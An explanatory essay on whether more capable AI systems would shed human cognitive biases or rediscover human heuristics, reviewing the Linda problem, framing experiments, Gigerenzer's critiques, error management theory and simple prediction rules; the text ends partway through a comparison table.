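# Would cognitive biases vanish from a smarter AI, or would it rediscover human shortcuts?

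## What is a cognitive bias, and what could make one vanish?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Systematic errors lean the same way each time and across people, whereas errors that scatter evenly around the right answer are noise. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in the early 1970s, and researchers have since described many biases, such as overestimating how often dramatic accidents happen, trusting one's own answers too much, and letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it.

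Most explanations of cognitive biases involve heuristics, or shortcuts, which are procedures for reaching a judgment or choice using only part of the available information or computation. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball outfielder under a high ball. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This ignores wind, spin, air resistance and the ball's initial speed, but still brings the player to where the ball lands. Heuristics don't always produce biases, but some do. For example, people judge how probable an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind. *Humans* (Griffiths, 2019) describes a snorkeller who, as a result, worries far too much about sharks and not enough about the tiny worms on the coral.

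In the 1950s and 1960s, computer scientists used "heuristic" as a positive term for methods that let a machine play chess or find a proof without checking every possibility. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that "heuristics and biases" became a single phrase only in the 1970s, when it was used to explain why people are not smart.

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard of correctness to measure it against. One standard is logic. Another is Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equals its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. For choices, the usual standard is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Researchers can instead measure success in a given environment,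 such as how often a rule of thumb picks the better of two job candidates. A shortcut can violate a formal rule and still work well in practice, which is a large part of why psychologists still argue about how irrational people are.

### Other meanings of the word

Three neighbouring ideas share the name and cause a good deal of confusion.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) defines inductive bias as anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusion. A robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies mostly on data, while a gazelle that runs within hours of birth relies mostly on inductive bias. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations. Having one is therefore not an error, though a badly chosen one can lead to errors.

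Statistical bias is the difference between an estimating procedure's average result, over many repetitions, and the true value. A bathroom scale that always reads one kilogram heavy is statistically biased. Most people would still prefer it to an unbiased scale whose readings are right on average but swing by ten kilograms.

Social prejudice, which is what newspapers usually mean by "AI bias", is the unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to. It can occur without any error in reasoning. For example, a program that correctly predicts whom a prejudiced employer would have hired makes no mistake about probability, but its predictions repeat the employer's prejudice.

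### A pair of gambles

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published two hypothetical choices that illustrate a cognitive bias with an explicit standard. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds on top of whatever they owned, then choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

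| Starting gift | Safe option, and final amount | Risky option, and final amount | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gain 500: 1,500 | Even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing: 2,000 or 1,000 | Safe (84%) |
| 2,000 | Lose 500: 1,500 | Even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing: 1,000 or 2,000 | Risky (69%) |

The final amounts are identical. Both groups faced a choice between 1,500 for certain and a coin toss between 1,000 and 2,000. Neither answer is wrong taken alone, since a cautious person may take the 1,500 and a bold one the toss. The trouble lies in giving both. Write *u* for the value a person puts on a final amount. Taking the safe option in the first question requires

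*u*(1,500) > ½ *u*(1,000) + ½ *u*(2,000),

and taking the risky option in the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No way of valuing final amounts satisfies both. Different people answered the two questions, so the data do not catch any one individual in the contradiction. But if the groups were alike, at least 53% of people would have given the conflicting pair of answers, since 84 and 69 add up to 153.

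Kahneman and Tversky explained this as a shortcut. Within each question, both options include the same gift, so people ignore it and look only at the gain or loss that remains. They then tend to play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses. Ignoring what two options have in common is usually a sensible way to save effort, but here it makes the answer depend on how the experimenter divided the money between the gift and the options.

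### Two predictions about smarter machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made the most direct case that a more capable machine would not share such biases, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. He argued that the perfectly rational agent of classical economics describes people poorly but will describe AI systems much better. Evolution removes a weakness only if it does harm in situations that actually occur. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. An AI able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for such weaknesses in advance, including ones that no rival had yet exploited, and would have a reason to repair them because each one wastes resources.

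*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) claims that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. The word "approximate" matters because, in a talk on that paper, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) said the machine has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". It might therefore keep a bias that would take too many resources to remove.

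Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), reached a similar view for different reasons. A digital mind could "potentially overcome most if not all" human biases, either by rewriting its procedures to suit its surroundings or by using its growing computing power, and a machine built from scratch might never have them. Sotala pointed out that more intelligent people are less prone to some biases, including overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited computation causes at least part of the problem. This is at most weak evidence, because differences among people may be a poor guide to differences between people and machines. The prediction also depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, which Sotala treated as an open question.

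Kahneman, who helped make human biases famous, shared the expectation. In 2017 remarks published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he recalled telling a novelist how a robot in a love triangle would differ from the two humans. He said the robot would be better at statistical reasoning, less taken with stories, and wiser, because wisdom is "broad framing" and people think narrowly. In the pair of gambles, broad framing would mean adding the gift to the options before choosing, which removes the conflict. But most of Kahneman's argument concerned noise. If a researcher fits a simple equation to a clinician's own past judgments, the equation predicts outcomes better than the clinician does because it is consistent. It can't correct a systematic bias in those judgments, so the example is better evidence that machines will be more consistent than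 that they will be unbiased.

The other prediction is that shortcuts will return wherever problems are hard and uncertain. It goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who held that people "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that meets a standard they have set as good enough. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that Simon attributed this to the nature of the task as well as to the limits of the brain. Chess, for example, has an optimal line of play, but there are too many possible games for any computer or mind to find it. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that most problems of interest are intractable in this sense, which is why AI engineers use heuristics too.

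Gigerenzer goes further, claiming that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones even when gathering and processing information takes no effort, because chance patterns in the data mislead complicated methods more easily. He mostly offers advice about machines, though. In the Fractal interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he says that AI succeeds in stable situations, where tomorrow resembles yesterday, and recommends using psychology to make machines smarter in unstable ones. This advice implies that machines might not find the shortcuts on their own.

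Griffiths argues that always taking the action with the highest expected utility, however hard that action is to compute, is beyond "any realistic organism, whether it be a human being or a computer". Every real system therefore has to take shortcuts, and those shortcuts produce biases. But Griffiths expects machines to share human traits only where they face the same constraints. Human minds have about a lifetime of experience, one brain of fixed size, and no way to copy their contents into another head. Machines can escape all three limits.

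Omohundro and Griffiths disagree less than their slogans suggest. Omohundro expects a machine to drop its irrationalities if doing so takes little enough time and computing power, while Griffiths expects it to keep some because dropping them always takes some of both. They still disagree about how much human bias a machine could remove within those limits. Gigerenzer's disagreement with Omohundro is deeper, because if a shortcut works better than longer reasoning even when time and computing power are unlimited, a self-improving machine has no reason to remove it.

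### How a machine acquires habits of reasoning

Most present AI systems are neural networks, which come to reason as they do through training. A neural network is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it an example, measure how far the output is from the desired output, calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting procedure in advance, and often nobody can work it out from the weights afterwards.

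A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, a word or part of a word, from everything before it. It writes by repeatedly adding a predicted piece to the text and then predicting the next one. Developers usually then train it on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This method requires a way to score the result, but no examples of the right action.

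Training of this kind is more like the bird's evolution than Omohundro's self-inspecting machine. It corrects faults that raise the measured error, or lower the reward, on the examples used. A faulty habit that does neither can survive. A system that is good at many things may or may not also look for its own untested weaknesses.

### Where a bias could come from

The remedy for a bias depends on its cause. The following list has four causes and one false alarm. It is a way to sort evidence and proves nothing by itself, because a bias may have several causes and the list may be incomplete.

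Of the causes of bias, too little computation best fits Omohundro's and Sotala's prediction. Sotala gives the example of a person who is asked how much a company will have grown in five years and instead answers the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. More thinking time or a faster machine would make it possible to consider why the growth might stop. The Rubik's cube is a small-scale example of such a change. The fastest human solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences, work through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and need about 50 moves. Griffiths notes that computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which is never more than 20 moves, and that these solutions have little visible structure. Enough computation makes the human shortcut unnecessary for the cube, but no foreseeable amount would do so for chess.

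Too little data is a different problem, because extra thinking cannot supply observations that nobody has made. A learner with few examples must rely on its inductive bias, and will err in a consistent direction wherever that bias does not match the world. More data would fix this, and machines can often get it. Griffiths estimates that the text used to train GPT-3, already an old language model, would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. But data stay scarce for everyone in cosmology, or when a system has only just met a user. The economist Camerer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics*, suggests that human judgment may resemble a learning program that overfits, mistaking accidents of past cases for patterns because nothing in it penalises needless complexity. If so, people err by simplifying too little rather than too much, and engineers already know how to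 add the missing penalty. Kahneman, replying to Camerer, doubted that overconfidence in people and in software comes from the same process.

Some apparent biases arise because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that missing a fire does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. An alarm that minimises expected harm should sound whenever 99*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of fire, which means whenever *p* exceeds 1%. Most of its warnings may then be false, and someone who counts only right and wrong warnings will call it biased. A smarter alarm would behave the same way at any given probability. Better evidence would reduce the number of false warnings, because fewer cases would be doubtful, but the alarm would stop favouring caution only if the relative harms changed. A capable system can keep belief and action separate by accurately reporting a 2% chance of fire and sounding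 the alarm anyway. People may not always manage this. Sotala mentions the theory that humans evolved to overrate their own prospects because confidence attracts allies, in which case the bias is in the belief itself.

An AI can also acquire a bias by copying people. A language model lowers its training error by predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If most writers make the same mistake, the best prediction repeats it. Greater capability would not fix this and could make the imitation more exact. Fixing it requires different text, different raters, or a reward tied to answers that someone can check independently. An inherited bias is one that an AI has because its training text or human raters had it. A rediscovered shortcut is a human-like heuristic that a system reaches by optimising a task, without copying people. The two can look identical in a transcript, but only a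 rediscovered shortcut supports the view that any capable learner would end up with something like human heuristics.

Finally, the standard of correctness may have been wrong, in which case there was no error to remove. Griffiths criticizes expected utility on these grounds when it ignores the time and computation that thinking takes, and proposes resource rationality instead, which means making the best use of limited time and computation. Much behavior that looks defective by the old standard is rational by the new one. A standard that is too loose would excuse everything, however, and when the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why people eat sugar and fat that they know are bad for them, Griffiths conceded that resource rationality does not explain all poor choices. In the 1979 gambles, people's answers are inconsistent only if the final amount of money is all that matters. A person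 who really minds handing back 500 more than never having had it faces two different choices, and may answer them differently without contradiction. To defend the answers this way, one would have to show that the feeling persists when the question is reworded, and that the person still wants to give both answers after seeing the two sets of final amounts side by side.

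## Are human heuristics errors or adaptations?

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the article that launched psychology's heuristics-and-biases programme, Tversky and Kahneman described three mental shortcuts as "highly economical and usually effective", but also as sources of predictable error. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. With availability, they judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it.

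"Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases", which Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky reprinted in a 1982 book of the same title, opens by comparing mental shortcuts to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. Sharpness is usually a fair guide, but objects look farther away than they are in mist and nearer than they are in very clear air.

Gigerenzer, the programme's most persistent critic, also thinks heuristics are useful. He disputes whether the supposed errors are errors, and whether terms like "representativeness" explain anything. A smarter machine would have nothing to correct in the cases where he is right that people made no error.

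### The Linda problem

Both sides kept returning to an example from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

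- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the second statement. This breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. Write *T* for "bank teller" and *F* for "active feminist". Then

P(*T*) = P(*T* and *F*) + P(*T* and not *F*).

The last term can't be negative, so *T* is at least as probable as *T* and *F*, whatever anyone believes about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was representativeness, since adding a fitting detail increases resemblance even though it can't increase probability. When they asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked active feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last.

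Tversky and Kahneman had started with a subtler test, hiding the two statements in a list of eight and expecting people to notice the overlap. But 89% of students with no background in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", and so did 85% of doctoral students in decision science. The researchers then tried a series of "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people follow the rule.

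| Task | People | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| The same ratings, with "bank teller" reworded as bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist | 75 | 57% |
| Choose a statement to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement's probability, for graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

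People who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The ratings were meant to test whether this explains the error. People have less reason to read the phrase that way when they rate each statement separately, yet the error rate barely changed. It did fall when the shorter statement specified "whether or not" the bank teller was a feminist. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

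Medical expertise didn't prevent the error either. One problem described a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for whom shortness of breath would be typical and partial paralysis very unusual. Most doctors ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five problems of this kind, the error rate averaged 91%. Of 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several the patient might have, so the error can't be explained by doctors reading a single symptom as "this symptom and nothing else". When another 24 physicians discussed their own answers as a group, they didn't defend those answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

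The doctors' reaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had understood the question in some other reasonable sense. Students were less troubled, and one accepted the rule but then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion", which is roughly what Gigerenzer suspected.

### Gigerenzer's objections

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, pointed out that "probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that have little to do with mathematical probability. Linda may well be more plausible as a feminist bank teller than as just a bank teller. He also cited studies in which 20 to 50% of people took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and 10 to 20% took "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" to mean "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist". People make these inferences almost instantly, and Gigerenzer considered them a mark of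 intelligence. If he is right, a machine that understands conversation well might also give the "wrong" answer because it makes the same inferences.

His better-known objection concerns frequency formats, which ask for counts instead of probabilities. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, reported experiments by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler in which 91% and 83% of people made the Linda error when they ranked probabilities. When Fiedler instead asked how many women like Linda, out of 100 or some other number, were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the error rates were 22% and 17%.

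Tversky and Kahneman found the effect first. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question, which is an error because the second group is part of the first. Asking for the number of men out of 100 instead reduced the error rate to 25%, and also asking how many of the men were over 55 reduced it to 11%.

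Frequency formats also help with Bayes' rule. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

Researchers gave a slightly less complete version of this problem to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. Only 18% gave the correct answer of about 2%, and almost half said 95%. Most had neglected the base rate, meaning how common the disease is. The problem is much easier when stated in counts. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about one in 51 people who test positive is ill. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that 12% of Stanford students solved the original version, 76% solved a version in counts, and 92% solved it when they also marked the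 cases on a grid of squares. The version in counts also supplied some information missing from the original, but Gigerenzer attributes only a small part of the improvement to this.

Gigerenzer attributed the improvement to simpler arithmetic, since counts need fewer steps than percentages. That is a good reason not to call people hopeless at probability, but people who are given the problem in percentages still show the bias.

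Gigerenzer's treatment of overconfidence has the same difficulty. In one experiment, 80 people answered general-knowledge questions and gave their confidence in each answer. Their average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right. When asked afterwards how many of each set of 50 they had got right, they estimated 52%, almost exactly the true figure. Gigerenzer concluded that the illusion had gone, because confidence in a single answer and success over many answers are different things, and to compare them is to compare "apples with oranges". But an average confidence of 67% implies about 33 right answers out of 50, and they expected only 26. If they had accepted bets on each answer at odds matching their stated confidence, they would have lost money.

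This dispute stems from a disagreement about what probability is. Frequentists hold that a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, so a single event has none. On that view, the conjunction rule doesn't apply to Linda, and ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" doesn't violate it. This defence doesn't cover the bet in the table. The ticket that pays if Linda is a bank teller pays whenever the feminist-bank-teller ticket does, and also pays if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Preferring it requires no theory of probability, yet 56% chose the other ticket.

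Gigerenzer has a stronger point when he asks where the facts in a problem come from. In an earlier study, Kahneman and Tversky told people that personality sketches had been drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. People's estimates of the chance that a sketch described an engineer hardly differed between the two pools. But the experimenters had made the sketches up, and people outside the laboratory rarely have to guess the job of someone chosen at random. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had people draw the sketches from an urn themselves, most of the neglect of the pool's makeup disappeared. Some of that neglect therefore reflected a reasonable doubt about how the experimenters had chosen the sketch.

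The philosophical paper *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* finds that Gigerenzer's position is milder than his opponents made it sound. He accepts that there can be standards for judging single cases, but objects that psychologists assumed they knew what those standards were. Gigerenzer (2018) later criticised behavioural economists on similar grounds, arguing that they blame the mind whenever people depart from rational choice theory and seldom question the theory.

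He also objected that the heuristics were too vague to test because they could explain opposite results. If people neglect a base rate, a researcher can attribute this to representativeness, and if they give the base rate too much weight, to anchoring.

### The 1996 reply and a joint experiment

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that asking for frequencies doesn't generally eliminate biases. In one example, from the 1983 paper, students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", with a median answer of 13.4. Others estimated how many have "n" as their sixth letter, with a median of 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the second number should be at least as large. People made this error even though both questions asked for a count, because "ing" words come to mind more easily.

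Kahneman and Tversky also ran a version of the Linda problem that asked for counts. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports that most students who estimated both classes obeyed the conjunction rule. But when one group estimated the number of bank tellers and another estimated the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group's average was clearly higher. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people still rely on resemblance when they think in counts, and that seeing both classes together lets them catch the mistake.

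Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed that stating problems as frequencies removes every error, and that he had published models of when it fails. He added that when two groups give different estimates, no individual has contradicted themselves. This is logically correct, and it is also true of the 1979 gambles. But it is a weaker defense in practice, because people outside the laboratory usually hear only one version of a story. Tversky and Kahneman had already argued that separate groups therefore give the more realistic picture of everyday reasoning.

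Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, attributed the error to the ambiguity of "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either group, and "bank tellers and active feminists" can be read the same way. He asked groups of 30 students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit different descriptions. The error seemed to disappear when the wording was unambiguous. On average, the students estimated 132 bank tellers, 337 "bank tellers and active feminists", and only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

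Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter together in what they called an adversarial collaboration, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which can hardly mean both groups combined. He predicted that it would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda, with different people answering in each column.

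| Experiment | Other categories to judge | Bank tellers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second, but the two still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar and colleagues used the arrangement that had favoured Hertwig, with no other categories, and still found the conjunction effect with both wordings, at about half a standard deviation. So the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect in the Linda problem. But they found no conjunction effect when they described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans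 and about Republicans who are artists.

These results suggest that the conjunction error is real, but 85% is a poor guide to how common it is. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1983 that they had designed their problems to bring the error out. Most people can follow the conjunction rule when a problem's layout draws attention to it, but many judge by resemblance when it doesn't.

### When one mistake costs more than another

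Another defence of bias is error management theory, which Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000 and Haselton and Nettle developed in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). It holds that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection should have favoured tendencies that avoid it, even if they cause many minor mistakes. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *The evolution of error* that biases can therefore improve decisions.

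Suppose a walker sees something long and dark on the path. Mistaking a snake for a stick does 100 units of harm, and mistaking a stick for a snake does 1, because it leads to a short detour. As with the fire alarm, the detour is worth taking whenever the chance of a snake exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. Over 1,000 such objects, 20 of them snakes, a walker who always detours suffers 980 units of harm, compared with 2,000 for one who never does, even though 98% of the detours are unnecessary.

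If the worse mistake does *z* times as much harm as the other, the threshold is 1/(1 + *z*). It falls quickly at first, from 50% when the harms are equal to 25% at three to one and 9% at ten to one. Raising the ratio to a hundred to one lowers it by only another eight percentage points. Even a modest difference in harm can therefore strongly skew behaviour, a point McKay and Efferson (2010) make in *The Subtleties of Error Management* using a more general model in which people choose somewhat erratically.

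They then raise a central objection to the theory. The walker can step aside every time without overestimating the danger, just as the alarm can sound while reporting a 2% chance of fire. In their example, a film star approaches every woman he meets because a 1% chance of success is enough to make it worthwhile. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will be rejected 98% of the time without believing anything false. Approaching all of them is the right choice under expected utility theory. So when one kind of error is worse than the other, that justifies cautious or bold action, but not yet a mistaken belief.

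McKay and Efferson argue that the theory reaches that conclusion only with a further assumption, that something limits the mind's ability to form accurate beliefs. An animal that can flee only when it thinks danger is more likely than not has to believe a 2% risk is over 50% before it will flee, and the false belief may save its life. An animal that can weigh harms separately would be worse off with an inflated belief, because it would count the harm of a bite twice. If it overestimated the risk tenfold and then applied the 1/101 rule, it would flee at a true risk of 0.1%, losing about 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.1.

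An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of animal or person they are watching. McKay and Efferson show that people become more cautious if they think danger is more likely, think it more harmful, or become more convinced that one kind of mistake is worse than the other in this situation. Infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same behaviour.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate these explanations in an experiment. They made some errors more costly than others and used a cue meant to trigger "hyperactive agency detection", a supposed evolved tendency to sense a living agent behind ambiguous events. The unequal costs changed people's choices, but the cue had no detectable effect, so the experiment found evidence only for the explanation that doesn't require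 false beliefs. However, the cue may have been too weak, and their model indicates that distorted thinking can be hard to detect in behaviour, because beliefs often still move in the right direction unless the bias is strong.

### Do ability, training or money remove biases?

If biases came only from a lack of ability or effort, people with more ability or stronger financial incentives should show few of them. The evidence is mixed, and how the question is presented seems to matter a great deal. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, training in statistics reduced the Linda error to 36% when people rated the statements directly, but had almost no effect when the statements were scattered through a longer list. Both groups seem to have had the same intuition, which the trained people overruled when they noticed the conflict.

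The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, to measure ability. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they reported that 121 of 150 students made the Linda error with both statements in view. Those 121 had scored 82 points lower on average than the 29 who avoided it, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider large.

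Their later paper, *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), found a much weaker link between ability and bias. Across seven studies, SAT scores had little or no relation to anchoring, base-rate neglect or the conjunction effect, mostly in tests where each student saw only one version of a problem. The same was true of myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. In one task, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American one, and students with higher SAT scores were no more even-handed.

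Ability did help with some other problems, including belief bias, where people accept a bad argument because its conclusion happens to be true, and probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red 70% of the time and green 30%, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). As in the side-by-side Linda problem, someone who stops to think about these problems has what they need to find the better answer. Someone who sees only one version of an anchoring or framing question has no sign that there is anything to correct.

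Offering people money does surprisingly little to prevent these errors. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, and it is a third less likely to start at any given roll. But it has more green, so it looks more like what this die would produce. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

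A prize of $25 may be too small to make people think hard, so the biases seen in experiments could reflect a lack of effort. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, using laboratory tasks that included anchoring and base-rate neglect. The highest reward was worth more than a month's income. Students took about 40% longer to answer when the stakes were that high, but their performance improved only slightly on some tasks and not at all on others, and no bias came close to disappearing. Lack of effort therefore explains at most a small part of these biases, and spending longer with the same way of thinking doesn't help much.

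It is much less clear how much of this applies to machines. The students in these studies all have the same kind of brain and differ far less from one another than from a computer. If anchoring is caused by a limit that every human brain shares, comparing students' SAT scores can't reveal it, because no student lacks the limit. A machine could therefore be free of a bias even if the bias has almost no correlation with SAT scores among students. A strong correlation wouldn't justify extrapolating to a far more capable system either. It would reflect what happens as people get better at noticing and applying rules they have learned, and a machine might get its answers in some other way.

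Tversky and Kahneman noted that a person could always obey the conjunction rule by breaking every event into elementary possibilities and adding up their probabilities, but that this is often impractical. A computer can do it easily for a small problem. But 30 yes-or-no facts about Linda produce more than a billion combinations, and ordinary life involves far more than 30 facts, so computers face this limit too.

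### Which adaptive explanations hold up?

Caution about possible dangers has a good adaptive explanation, as long as it is an explanation of what people do. Ignoring a stated base rate can also be sensible when it is unclear how the case was selected. Resemblance is a reasonable guide to probability because common things tend to be typical. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this, but also gave examples in which the more representative thing is less common. Most students thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic, but most of another group correctly judged that more actresses vote Democratic.

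A useful shortcut can still give a wrong answer, and some of these errors have no good defence. The students who bet on the longer dice sequence gave up part of their chance of winning $25 and got nothing in return. In 1982, professional forecasters made a similar error on a question close to their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion made the prediction a more plausible story, but adding an event to a prediction cannot raise its probability. Myside bias is harder to classify. Defending one's own side may well bring social rewards, but those rewards would more easily explain why people argue unfairly in public than why they would need to misjudge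 the evidence in private.

Adaptive explanations are easy to invent when a theorist can decide afterwards which mistake was worse. The theorist can explain overconfidence by saying that missed opportunities were worse than failures, and underconfidence by saying the opposite. Gigerenzer made the same criticism of representativeness, and his remedy applies here too. An explanation should describe the process precisely enough to predict when the bias will appear, vanish or reverse. To test error management, researchers should measure the consequences of both mistakes before looking at the behaviour, then change those consequences and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They should also ask people how likely they think the danger is, preferably with a reward for accuracy, because people can act cautiously even when they judge the danger accurately.

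Mellers and colleagues also recommend that, before any data come in, each side in such a dispute identify results that would change its mind at least a little and say how it would interpret an unwelcome outcome. The arbiter records these answers so that nobody can later misremember what they predicted. If a bias persists after a test reverses which error is worse, its defenders can still argue that the errors had different consequences for our ancestors, but they then need evidence for this other than the bias itself.

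## When does a simple rule predict better than a full analysis?

The Linda problem measures people's answers against the rules of probability. Gigerenzer's best evidence for heuristics is instead based on how often a rule predicts correctly. By that standard, a rule that ignores most of the available information sometimes beats one that uses all of it. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect.

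### Take-the-best and tallying

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and knows only four yes-or-no facts about each. Psychologists call such facts cues. A cue's validity is how often it has pointed to the right answer, counting only pairs in which one city had the feature and the other didn't. As an invented example, if in each of 20 known pairs only one city had a top-league football team, and that city was the larger in 18 of them, the cue's validity is 90%.

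| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Top-league football team | 90% | Yes | No |
| University | 75% | No | Yes |
| Trade fair | 70% | No | Yes |

Take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that cue favours. Neither city is a capital, so the next cue is the football team. City A has one and City B doesn't, so take-the-best picks City A regardless of the remaining cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city, weighting them equally, and picks City B by two to one.

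The usual statistical method for this problem is linear regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights for each city. It chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Unlike take-the-best and tallying, it also accounts for overlap between cues. For example, if cities with universities usually have trade fairs too, those two cues partly repeat each other.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 datasets. The tasks included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. They fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages.

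| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
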